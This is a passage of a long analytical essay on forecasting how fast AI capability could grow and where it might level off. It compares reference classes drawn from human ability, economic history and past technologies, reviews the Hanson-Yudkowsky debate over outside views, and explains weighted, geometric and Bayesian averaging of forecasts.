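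Efficiency limits imply an amount of computing rather than a level of ability. Forethought equates a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with three OOMs, so 6 to 16 OOMs is about two to five such jumps. A forecaster still has to guess what an AI two jumps ahead could do, usually by comparing it with people or animals. In practice, then, turning the efficiency estimate into a forecast of capability requires one of the other comparisons.

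The crossing times differ by a factor of about 100, from six months to half a century. AI's own record gives some reason to doubt the six-month figure. Dropping it and recalculating the chess figure at today's rate of growth in effective compute leaves crossing times of three and nine years.

### Growth rates from economic history

Takeoff forecasts are often based on comparisons with past economic growth instead. In 2023, the journalist Ramani and the AI researcher Wang wrote that trend growth in income per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year, even with steam engines, electricity, computers and the internet. At 3% a year, income doubles in about 23 years. They accept that AI could speed up growth, but think we should expect hugely different growth only if there is strong evidence for it.

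In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over a much longer period, two million years, and found three growth modes. Output doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode. The world economy as a whole still grows more slowly than the industrial mode. Growth was about 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. If a fourth mode sped up growth by a factor between those two, output would double every 9 to 16 days.

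Tom Davidson's report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), falls between these two. It defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate, and concludes that AI could plausibly cause it this century.

| Comparison | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Leading economies since industrialisation (per person) | At most 3% | At least 23 years |
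| Davidson's threshold for explosive growth (world output) | 30% | 2.6 years |
| A fourth growth mode like Hanson's earlier ones (world output) | At least 8 million-fold | 9 to 16 days |

The shortest and longest doubling times differ by a factor of more than 500, depending on where in the same history each forecast starts. Growth in the leading economies has been very steady since industrialisation, but over the last 10,000 years growth has sped up enormously. Hanson's forecast also relies on only two transitions, which is a very small reference class. The record of leading economies is not much bigger, because they all belong to a single industrial era.

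Davidson tries to settle which comparison to use by asking why growth stopped accelerating. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output again. The loop broke when people in rich countries began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer led to more researchers. AI could restore it, because a company can use its income to run more AI workers. If that explanation is right, the past 150 years are a good guide to future growth unless AI can do nearly all the work.

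Ramani and Wang expect the second kind of economy for a long time. Their example is an economy that produces only articles and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster but doesn't help with construction, the economy might only double, because people would still need buildings. Research has the same weakness, as Thorstad also argues. Ramani and Wang quote the economist Matt Clancy, who thinks that automating most, but not all, of the steps of invention might produce no lasting acceleration.

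Robotics was one of their main examples of a step that AI couldn't do. In 2023 they also doubted that companies would pay for another tenfold increase in computing power. That was too pessimistic, since training compute has grown about fivefold a year, but their general argument about bottlenecks doesn't depend on that prediction. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, in World Commerce Review, finds that such bottlenecks matter but that AI can overcome them if it takes over new tasks fast enough. It adds that even when the conditions for explosive growth hold, that growth may take many decades to show in output if the feedback is only just strong enough. Ordinary growth in 2030 would therefore not prove Davidson wrong.

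Forecasters also have to choose the shape of the acceleration. In some models, growth accelerates so quickly that output becomes infinite on a particular date. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that AI is less likely to follow such a path than recent models suggest, because the time for each cycle of the feedback loop would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. Suppose instead that each new AI takes three months to build, and that the first multiplies capability by 2, the next by 4, the next by 8 and so on. Capability then grows about a thousandfold in the first year and 67 million-fold in the second. This is much faster than exponential growth, but capability remains finite on every date. Ord thinks forecasters have neglected this kind of growth.

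Economic growth is an indirect measure of takeoff because it captures AI's effects on the economy, not AI capability itself. Effective compute for AI already doubles about every 3.6 months, while economic growth has barely sped up. An economic growth rate of 3% a year is therefore no reason to expect AI capability to grow at the same rate.

### How often technologies jump

A very fast takeoff would break AI's own trend, so it also helps to know how often other technologies have broken theirs. *Discontinuous progress in history* (AI Impacts, 2020) covers 37 trends, including ship size, bridge length and the power of explosives. A jump counted as large if a single advance was worth more than 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Ten events clearly met this threshold, including the first nuclear weapons and the first nonstop transatlantic flight.

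Large jumps occurred in 32% of the trends, at an average rate of about one per trend every thousand years. At that rate, a given trend would have about a 1% chance of a large jump in the next decade. AI Impacts had looked for trends where it suspected jumps, so even 1% is probably too high for an ordinary technology. Smaller jumps were more common, and about half the trends had at least one jump of some size.

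These figures are a good reason to doubt that any particular technology is about to leap ahead, but the threshold makes little sense for AI. Bridges got longer so slowly that one ambitious project could equal a century of progress. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a century of progress is 100 OOMs, three times as much as Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think AI could gain with all of the Sun's energy. A ten-year jump would be 10 OOMs, nearly all the room for improvement that Forethought expects in software. An AI takeoff could therefore change the world without coming close to AI Impacts' definition of a large jump. A base rate for AI would have to measure jumps by their size rather than by the years of progress they replaced.

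In a survey by METR (2025), experts gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, to a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute by 2029. When asked to assume that AI does better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts hardly changed their answer, but the superforecasters raised theirs to 18%. Most of the disagreement between the two groups therefore seems to have been about how soon AI would be good at research, rather than what would happen once it was.

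Superforecasters have a poor record on that question. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls that in 2022 a group of them gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it achieved in July 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the following 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The superforecasters' 8% is therefore probably too low.

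### Measuring AI in units of human researchers

The most prominent forecast of a fast takeoff, the AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario, measures AI against the range of human ability. The group tries to predict when AI will match the best human researchers and what it will do after that. *When Decades Become Days*, a commentary on AI 2027, quotes the scenario's description of an AI called Agent-5 as "twice as far beyond the best human genius" as that genius is beyond a typical scientist at a leading AI company.

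The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) quantifies this for research taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running. In the original version, a researcher three standard deviations above the median had 3.7 times as much taste, and the model multiplies by 3.7 again for every further three standard deviations, even beyond the human range. If a genius is three standard deviations above a typical scientist, Agent-5 is nine above and has 3.7³, or about 50, times as much taste. By August 2026 the project's forecasters were using values between 4 and 4.35, which would raise Agent-5's multiple to between 64 and 82.

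Alexander took the same step with chess, and it has the same weakness here. The gap between good and excellent humans is fairly easy to observe, but no data show that three such gaps in a row are equally valuable, or that anything could be 50 times as good at choosing experiments as a typical researcher. One commenter on the model had no idea whether this was true. The rule has little effect on forecasts of when AI will reach the top of the human range, but a large effect on forecasts of how fast it will improve afterwards.

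In November 2026 the project moved its forecasts to much earlier dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also put the chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Three months earlier Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

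Their main reason was METR's investigation of Anthropic, which estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a 1.7-times speed-up from AI alone, which matches 2^0.8. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

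METR's estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3. The same conversion turns that range into a speed-up from AI of 1.2 to 2.4 times, the low end of which is no higher than the speed-up Lifland and colleagues consider for May. Outsiders also can't check the estimate properly. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors.

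Lifland and colleagues used several methods to get from the speed-up to a date.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much each point on Epoch AI's capability index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
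| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much employees think AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The dates agree to within about a year and a half, but they could easily all be wrong together, because all the methods extend recent trends at AI companies to a threshold defined by human researchers, and several use the same few months of data. If Anthropic's recent models were unusually good for reasons that won't recur, every date in the table would be too early.

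Cotra (2026) interprets METR's report similarly in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra thinks the company has already met this definition. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation and saw only the redacted report.

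Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts most of this but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Past observations are noisy, and when growth is accelerating, a small change in the acceleration moves the predicted date a lot. Mowshowitz also finds it odd that a single report changed so many minds, when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster progress for months.

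### Naam's case against runaway self-improvement

Ramez Naam's *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) reached a very different conclusion six weeks before METR's report. Naam agrees that AI already helps to improve AI, and expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But Naam calculates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, let alone run away. At the strength Naam estimates, each improvement leads to a much smaller one, and the effect dies out.

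Like Thorstad, Naam argues that ideas get harder to find, so better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. Lambert (2026), who works in the AI industry, makes a similar case in *Lossy self-improvement*. Lambert expects AI coding assistants to bring a year or more of rapid progress, but thinks friction and growing complexity will prevent a fast takeoff.

The two forecasts are partly about different events. Lifland and colleagues date the arrival of an AI that can replace human researchers, whereas Naam asks whether even fully automated research would lead to an intelligence explosion. A superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 and then speed up progress for only a short time. The forecasts conflict over what happens after that arrival, and more over how fast AI improves than over how capable it becomes. Noah Smith, who published Naam's article, is undecided about an explosion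 but expects AI in 2040 to be far beyond people either way. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubts that the debate about AI safety should focus on whether one occurs.

The two sides disagree partly because they use different data. AI 2027 is a convenient test because both sides have compared its predictions with what actually happened.

| Measure | Progress compared with AI 2027 |
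|---|---|
| How much AI speeds up AI progress at Anthropic | 5 months ahead |
| The scenario's numerical predictions | About 75% of the predicted pace |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time in OpenAI's and Google's own work | Shorter by a factor of 111 and 114 |

The top row is from Lifland and colleagues. The middle row is from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), which originally put the pace at 65%, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo raised in July. The bottom row is from Naam. A factor of 111 is almost seven doublings, or about two years at the latest pace of METR's time horizons. Depending on the measure, reality is five months ahead of the scenario, moderately behind it or about two years behind it. All three could be correct, because an AI that only manages short tasks can still save researchers a lot of time if they give it thousands of those tasks.

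More measurement would settle some of this. Naam claims in a heading of a September article that there are no signs of acceleration, which conflicts with the speed-up Epoch AI found in three of four measures when reasoning models arrived. But people could have invented reasoning models without any help from AI, so the speed-up doesn't count much against Naam's claim that the loop is weak. The only figure that directly addresses the cause is METR's guess of 80%.

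New data alone moved the AI Futures Project's forecast by roughly a year. Between August and November, the group kept its model and its human yardstick and learned mainly that progress at Anthropic had sped up. Kokotajlo had put even odds on reaching the milestone by the end of 2028, and the whole group now expects it in 2027. That is a big change for three months, but much smaller than the group's disagreement with Naam, who doesn't expect a sudden explosion anytime soon. The two sides were already far apart in August, before METR's report.

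Most of the remaining gap comes from the choice of comparison. Naam measures how strongly today's AI, which still needs researchers to direct it, feeds back into its own development, and expects research to get harder as it has in other fields. The AI Futures Project compares AI with human researchers and expects the feedback to become much stronger when AI no longer needs them. Ramani and Wang's argument about bottlenecks gives a reason to expect weak feedback until the last human step disappears, so weak feedback in 2026 is roughly what both sides should predict. The 2026 evidence can't show how strong the feedback will be when AI does all the research.

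Existing research doesn't provide that number either. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used 2014–2024 data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. They found that it easily can in one version of their model and hardly can in the other. In a July note for METR (2026), two researchers who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* call the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the self-improvement loop. They list many ways an acceleration could die out, including shortages of data, chips and experiments, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

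AI companies could narrow the disagreement by publishing how fast they progress as AI takes over more of their research. If Anthropic goes from automating most of its work to nearly all of it and progress stays at about twice the old rate, Naam's comparison with other fields of research will look much more plausible. If the rate doubles again without a matching increase in computing power, the feedback loop is stronger than Naam thinks.

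## The dispute over whether reference classes can settle the question

Naam and the AI Futures Project disagree mostly because they compare AI with different things. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued since at least 2005 about whether past cases can resolve such disagreements. Hanson thinks even a rough comparison with the past usually beats a detailed theory of how something new will work. Yudkowsky thinks nothing in the past is similar enough to AI, so people choose whichever comparison supports what they already believe.

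### Hanson and Yudkowsky on method

In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, from a thread on the extropy-chat mailing list, Yudkowsky (2005) argued that an outside view needs past cases so similar that they are almost like repeated draws from the same barrel. Kahneman's curriculum team had such cases, because other teams had done nearly the same job. Nobody has built a series of human-level AIs, so he concluded that there is no outside view of when AI will arrive.

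Hanson suggested a class that would cover even an unprecedented event: all predictions of something the forecaster said was unlike anything that had ever happened. One could count how many of these predictions came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had made up this class after asking the question, with a good idea of what answer it would give. He asked why Hanson shouldn't instead use predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. There was also no existing list of such predictions, so whoever compiled one would have to decide what to include, and might remember mostly successes or mostly failures, depending on what they wanted to show.

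Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, accepted that excluding cases because of their outcomes could bias the result, but thought the inside view was so often bad that even a crude outside view would usually improve on it. Simple statistical formulas often beat experts' intuition, even though the world is more complicated than the formulas.

In 2008 Hanson applied this approach to AI, using the jumps in economic growth that came with farming and industry. Yudkowsky answered that June with *The Outside View's Domain*, an imaginary dialogue between Plato and a sceptic called Phaecrinon. Plato argues that the living must come from the dead, just as waking comes from sleep. Phaecrinon asks why death isn't more like a candle that burns out and stays out. Plato finds it self-evident that life is a cycle, and compares Phaecrinon to a software manager who insists that this project, unlike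 all the others, won't be late.

Neither can show that the other has chosen the wrong comparison. Yudkowsky argues that people who disagree about how something works can at least disagree about things they could test. Engineers landed a spacecraft on the Moon without any earlier landings to consult, because they understood the parts. But Yudkowsky ends with Plato's objection that two people who reason about mechanisms might agree on something foolish, and that either of the crude comparisons might have been more reliable. This is a serious worry for AI, because its workings are much less well understood than a rocket's.

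Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about AI takeoff at length that November, in posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson's main early example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team had demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. If any small group could improve its own tools fast enough to leave everyone else behind, Engelbart's looked like the one. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and its tools don't seem to have made it extraordinarily productive, even at improving those tools.

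Hanson explained the Engelbart case by arguing that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky thought the feedback was too weak, because better tools did little to improve the people using them. A single case can't show how often self-improvement stalls, but it is more useful for testing the two explanations. Both are about mechanisms, so even Hanson needed an inside view to explain why the example mattered.

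### When the causes of a trend change

Yudkowsky's best contribution to the 2008 debate was to say when a trend becomes a poor guide. In *The Weak Inside View*, he was willing to extend Moore's law from 2008 to 2015 because human engineers would still be designing the chips. He argued that it would be a mistake to extend it past the arrival of AI that thinks a million times faster than those engineers, because the trend depends partly on how fast people think. He predicted that progress would then speed up, but declined to say by how much.

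A commenter replied that computers already did a growing share of chip design, yet chips weren't improving any faster. Each generation was harder to design than the last, so designers needed the extra machine help just to keep up. Naam makes a similar argument about AI research in 2026. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no systematic way to resolve the disagreement, and he couldn't think of a historical case in which a trend and a theory about its causes had clashed so clearly.

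Hanson also did not rely on past trends alone, and asked why the growth jumps had happened and whether the same causes were still operating. When Yudkowsky asked how surprising a break in the pattern of jumps would be, Hanson put its probability at between a quarter and a half. A forecaster who accepts Hanson's reference class should therefore still assign substantial probability to other outcomes.

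### Where "reference class tennis" came from

The phrase seems to date from November 2009, when Yudkowsky remarked on how many disputes "end in a game of reference class tennis". He was commenting on *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* (taw, 2009), a LessWrong post about judging disputed claims by the record of similar ones. Yudkowsky suspected that people often reach a conclusion by intuition and then try to share the intuition by pointing to cases that look similar.

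Another commenter gave the example of meeting a bear, which could be classed as a land mammal, and so probably harmless, or as a carnivorous predator, and so probably dangerous. taw pointed out that most carnivorous predators are tiny insects, so that class is even safer than land mammals. Nobody would use either class to decide whether to run, because people already know what makes a bear dangerous, just as insurers know that smoking matters.

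taw nevertheless thought that a fairly bad reference class was far more reliable than the best inside view people could realistically manage. There is something to be said for this when looking inside is too difficult. One commenter imagined a school student trying to find out how many protons a gold atom has. The student can't do the experiments, so they have to judge which textbooks and teachers to trust. People outside AI companies are partly in the same position, because they can't see the companies' best models or much of their data.

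Yudkowsky developed the complaint in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). By then, three people had put self-improving AI into three different classes.

| Who chose the class | Past cases | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|
| taw | Beliefs that a new world is coming, none of which came true, according to taw | Nothing dramatic happens |
| Hanson | The arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry | The economy doubles every week or two |
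| Yudkowsky, to illustrate the problem | The origin of life, and the start of design by humans | Change is far greater than past trends suggest |

Whichever forecast comes true, people will be able to say afterwards that AI always belonged in the reference class behind it. Yudkowsky preferred to make vague predictions from causes rather than argue over reference classes.

### Yudkowsky's three objections

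Yudkowsky made three objections to this kind of argument in the 2010 essay and in a later reply to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had suggested that advanced AI might be a tool that gives advice, like Google Maps.

The most important objection is that AI differs from the members of the reference class more than they differ from one another. Google Maps and a restaurant guide have far more in common with each other than either has with a superhuman AI. By contrast, a student's past record is an excellent guide to when they will finish a new essay, because the new essay is about as similar to the old ones as those are to each other. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which is when they said they had usually finished similar work in the past.

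Yudkowsky also objects that people choose the members of a reference class for their outcomes. Someone who expects AI to stall can list technologies that stalled, and someone who expects a takeoff can list revolutions. Calling the list an outside view then hides the reasoning used to choose it. *Multitudinous outside views* similarly argues that a forecaster has to decide which events are similar before counting them to get a base rate, and that if this choice is subjective, the outside view starts to look like an inside view too.

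The remaining complaint is that people use the label to end the debate. In 2008 Hanson warned readers to expect "excuses" for treating AI as an exception, and suggested that people like inside views because these let them show off what they know. Yudkowsky found this unfair because it made any further argument look like vanity.

Hanson replied that one post was being mistaken for his whole position, and that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments in detail in many other posts. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson didn't usually try to stop discussion. Another commenter added that expecting someone's evidence to be weak isn't the same as refusing to hear it. That distinction seems right, and the complaint about ending debate is mostly about manners, since an arrogant forecaster can still have chosen a good reference class.

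Hanson's more substantial answer was that the two views lie on a continuum. Outside views use features that many people already know to be useful, while inside views rely on more specialised concepts and longer chains of reasoning. He therefore wanted to know how well concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" had worked for people who had used them before. The question is fair, and it applies to comparisons with past events too. Yudkowsky suggested listing those events without their labels and asking how much they reveal about AI. The invention of farming reveals rather little once it is no longer called a "singularity".

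A critic of the reply to Karnofsky pointed out that refusing to argue over reference classes can also be a way to win that argument. Someone who says that AI is best understood from its details has put it in the class of things best understood from their details, and that class also has a track record.

### What else people call the outside view

By 2021 people were using "outside view" for much more than reference classes. Kokotajlo's *Taboo “Outside View”* lists other things people call by that name, including extending a trend, deferring to experts or markets, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo's impression was that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. Ajeya Cotra's forecast of AI timelines appears on both Kokotajlo's list of outside views and the list of inside views.

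Kokotajlo thinks all of these methods are sometimes appropriate, but experiments supported one of them, and people trust the others more because they are also called "the outside view". For example, someone might move their forecast later "on the outside view" because they think people who work on AI risk tend to expect AI too soon. They have used intuition to decide how far to move it, and haven't looked for biases in the other direction. Kokotajlo recommends dropping the term and naming the method.

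This advice is useful for plateau forecasts because "On the outside view, AI will level off soon" could mean that most technologies level off, that a particular trend is slowing, that most economists expect it, or that superintelligence sounds absurd. Records of old technologies would be evidence for the first claim but not for the one about economists.

Kokotajlo also disputes the idea that, because nobody has seen an AI takeoff, forecasters must use the outside view. The outside view would work much better if people had seen many takeoffs. Having no precedents makes every method worse, and it may hurt the outside view the most.

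Yudkowsky worried that people would follow the advice by calling everything "reference class forecasting" instead. To prevent this, he proposed calling the method analogy if the new case differs from the examples more than they differ from each other. Another commenter thought this was only a difference of degree, since even someone predicting when they will finish their Christmas shopping has to decide whether to use the past ten years or their whole adult life. That's true, but the choice of examples greatly changes forecasts about AI, while it rarely makes much difference to the shopping prediction.

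The researcher Ben Garfinkel defended the term "outside view" because, in Garfinkel's experience, people usually made clear which trend or group of experts they meant. Garfinkel thought the word "the" did more harm, because it implied that each question had only one outside view. *Model Combination and Adjustment* had already recommended "an outside view" in 2013. Garfinkel also feared that people who gave up bad outside views would replace them with worse inside views. Kokotajlo answered that there was evidence that people neglected reference classes in some circumstances, but asked for evidence that they neglected the other things on the list.

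Later reviewers of Kokotajlo's post also wanted to keep the distinction. One had found it very helpful in practice, and noted that people still use the words "truth" and "capitalism" even though those are misused too. Another described outside views as reasoning from patterns and inside views as reasoning from mechanisms, without implying that either was better. The history of processors fits this description well. The steady rise in clock speeds was a pattern, and the leaking current that ended it was a mechanism. Neither was enough to predict the speeds that followed.

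### What forecasting tournaments show

Defenders of the outside view often cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose forecasting tournaments identified the superforecasters. Tetlock advises forecasters to start with how often similar events happen and then adjust for the details. Most questions in the tournaments have been about events such as elections, conflicts and economic changes within the next year or so. Reference classes suit these questions because there are many similar events and forecasters soon find out whether they were right.

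A question about where AI will level off has neither advantage. Yudkowsky also describes good long-range forecasting in modest terms, as taking a line that has been straight for 20 years, extending it for another five, and allowing for the chance that it bends. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) described forecasting tournaments as "in their infancy".

There is less systematic evidence about longer forecasts. In another discussion on LessWrong, a commenter pointed out that people have repeatedly expected coal, food or oil to run out and end economic growth. Anyone who ignored the details and looked at earlier decades would have correctly expected growth to continue. Yudkowsky responded with powered flight, nuclear weapons, the Moon landing and the Internet, which a forecaster would have missed by assuming that nothing unprecedented would happen. The commenter replied that none of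 these had much effect on the long-run growth rate. Both already knew how the examples had turned out, so their exchange is itself a game of reference class tennis.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since provided a fairer test with a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI and other topics. When the institute later checked the results, it found that both groups had underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks. For example, the superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

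Bad luck is a less plausible explanation for several surprises of that size than for one. The surprises aren't entirely separate mistakes, though, because anyone who underestimates the general pace of AI will be wrong about many benchmarks at once.

The tournament is better evidence against deferring to people with excellent records on other subjects than against the outside view. Trend extrapolation is also on Kokotajlo's list of outside views, and extending METR's trend for 2019 to 2025 gave a fairly good forecast for 2026. The tournament also does not show that a plateau is far away. Its questions covered a few years in which AI improved quickly, and a forecaster who was too pessimistic about those years could still be right about the level at which AI capability will plateau.

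### Four tests for a reference class

Yudkowsky was reluctant to list what makes a reference class good, because people would then argue that their favourite class met every condition. That could happen, but the dispute still suggests four tests that a class can clearly fail.

The forecaster should decide which cases belong in the reference class before looking at their outcomes. This answers Yudkowsky's complaint about Hanson's class of unprecedented predictions. A good membership rule would let a stranger compile the same list without knowing what the forecaster hopes to find. "Completed road projects" comes close to meeting that standard, unlike "huge changes in history."

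A reference class should also contain enough cases. Flyvbjerg and Budzier start with 20 to 30 projects. To see why a handful is too few, suppose that AI has passed the best humans on four tasks without stalling. If half of all tasks had a ceiling at human level, four randomly chosen tasks would still all lack one about 6% of the time, so four successes can't firmly rule out even a very common ceiling. Twenty-five successes would be about equally strong evidence against a ceiling on just a tenth of tasks.

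In a good reference class, the past cases levelled off for a reason that could also apply to AI. This criterion comes from Yudkowsky's warning about trends whose causes change and Hanson's question about whether the same causes are still operating. Applying it requires some understanding of mechanisms, so a forecaster can't choose a good class from outcomes alone.

Finally, the class should work on cases the forecaster held back. Hanson recommended something similar in December 2008. According to a summary by MinibearRex (2012), *Test Near, Apply Far*, people shouldn't invent concepts that apply only to distant things, and should make sure the concepts they use are already useful for nearby ones. If a method can't predict when printers or batteries will stop improving, we shouldn't have much confidence in its forecasts about AI.

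None of the four main comparisons passes all these tests.

| Comparison | Members fixed beforehand | Enough cases | Shared cause of levelling off | Success on held-out cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human range | No, the crossing times cover only tasks where AI has passed humans | No, four tasks, three of them board games | Only where AI depends on human examples or humans are near the limit | Mixed |
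| Animal cognition | No, people chose humans for their success | No, one large leap | Mostly not | No |
| Past technologies | Partly | Yes, dozens | Sometimes | Yes for the next few years, not for ceilings |
| Algorithmic progress | Mostly, as it is AI's own record | No, one technology | Yes | Not yet for the ceiling |

A list of how long AI took to cross the human range on different tasks can't include any task on which AI is stuck below the best human, so it makes a human-level plateau look less likely than it is. Later cases are a better test. Someone extrapolating from the board games would have been right about mathematics in 2026, where AI didn't stop at the level of the best humans, but badly wrong about how fast AI would cross the human range on ImageNet.

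The animal comparison is the weakest, because it rests on a single leap and most of the limits on brains don't apply to AI. Its testable version predicts a similar leap with each tripling of effective compute, and that prediction has failed so far. Animals can still show that a modest change can produce a large gain, since one example is enough to show that.

Past technologies are the only reference class with many cases and good forecasting results on data the forecaster hadn't used. But Farmer and Lafond and Sood and colleagues tested forecasts of costs and performance, not ceilings, and the choice of technologies wasn't neutral. Whether AI shares the cause of a past plateau depends on the technology. AI might run out of investors, as fast aircraft ran out of customers, but the physical limits on a jet engine's speed don't apply to it.

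Algorithmic progress is almost the reverse of road budgets, because a forecast depends on what slows it, and the only record of AI hasn't reached a ceiling yet. Forethought's estimate of the ceiling is a model of a mechanism, with a few inputs borrowed from other fields. It can't have the kind of track record that road budgets have, so forecasters should judge it by the parts they can test now, such as whether returns to research fall as software improves.

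Researchers could build a better reference class for at least one question, how far to trust people who predict plateaus. In the comments on taw's 2009 post, Hanson proposed collecting past disputes, recording the features of each one and who turned out to be right, and checking which rules of thumb had worked. Researchers could do this with publications that make the same kind of forecast every year or two, such as the chip industry's roadmaps, the *World Energy Outlook* and the UN's population projections. Using every edition would keep them from picking only the famous failures. They would record whether each forecast of a plateau named a cause, look for a pattern in half of the publications, and test it on the other half. If forecasts that named a cause did much better than those that only fitted a curve, that would be a good reason to treat the two kinds differently when forecasting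 AI.

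## Averaging over several reference classes

When no reference class is clearly right, a forecaster can combine forecasts from several. Luke Muehlhauser argues for this in *Model Combination and Adjustment* because each class captures some features of a case and ignores others, which makes relying on a single class risky. He also recommends adjusting the combined forecast for important details that the classes leave out, such as the leaking current that ended the rise in processor speeds.

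The combined forecast still depends on how the forecaster averages and how much weight each class gets.

### Two ways to average probabilities

The simplest method is a weighted average. If class *i* gives a probability *p*ᵢ and has a weight *w*ᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the combined probability is

*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ.

The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1. The forecaster raises each class's odds to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and converts the answer back into a probability:

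*O* = (*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁))^*w*₁ × … × (*p*ₙ/(1 − *p*ₙ))^*w*ₙ

*P* = *O*/(1 + *O*).

Suppose three equally weighted reference classes give chances of 90%, 50% and 1% that AI will pass some level of capability. The average of these probabilities is 47%. The corresponding odds are 9, 1 and 1/99. Their geometric mean is the cube root of 1/11, or about 0.45, which is equivalent to a probability of 31%.

The two methods differ mainly in how they treat extreme forecasts. If the 1% becomes 0.1%, the weighted average barely changes, but the geometric result falls to 17%. If it becomes zero, the geometric result is zero, whatever the other classes imply. This sensitivity is a serious drawback when averaging over reference classes, because thirty past cases without a success can't be used to tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. The geometric method makes more sense for combining forecasts from people who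 have each considered all the evidence and have good reasons for an extreme answer.

The geometric method does have the advantage of giving the same forecast whether the forecaster updates the three probabilities on new evidence before combining them or updates only the combined result. Suppose AI passes a test, and passing was twice as likely if AI will reach the level as if it won't. This likelihood ratio of two doubles the odds, so the geometric forecast rises from 31% to 47% either way.

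With a weighted average, updating before or after averaging gives the same answer, provided the weights are updated too. Updating the combined 47% gives 64%. Updating the three probabilities first gives 95%, 67% and 2%, and averaging these with the old weights wrongly gives 54%. The test result was more likely under the class that gave 90% than under the class that gave 1%, so the first class should gain weight.

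### Bayesian model averaging and combination

Bayesian model averaging corrects this by updating the weights as well. If *D* is the evidence and *M*ᵢ is the hypothesis that class *i* is the right one, then

*P*(event | *D*) = Σ *P*(event | *M*ᵢ, *D*) × *P*(*M*ᵢ | *D*)

*P*(*M*ᵢ | *D*) = *P*(*D* | *M*ᵢ) × *P*(*M*ᵢ) / Σ *P*(*D* | *M*ⱼ) × *P*(*M*ⱼ).

The second line multiplies each old weight by how likely the evidence was under that class, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. In the example, the weights go from a third each to 43%, 34% and 23%, and the forecast becomes 64% in either order.

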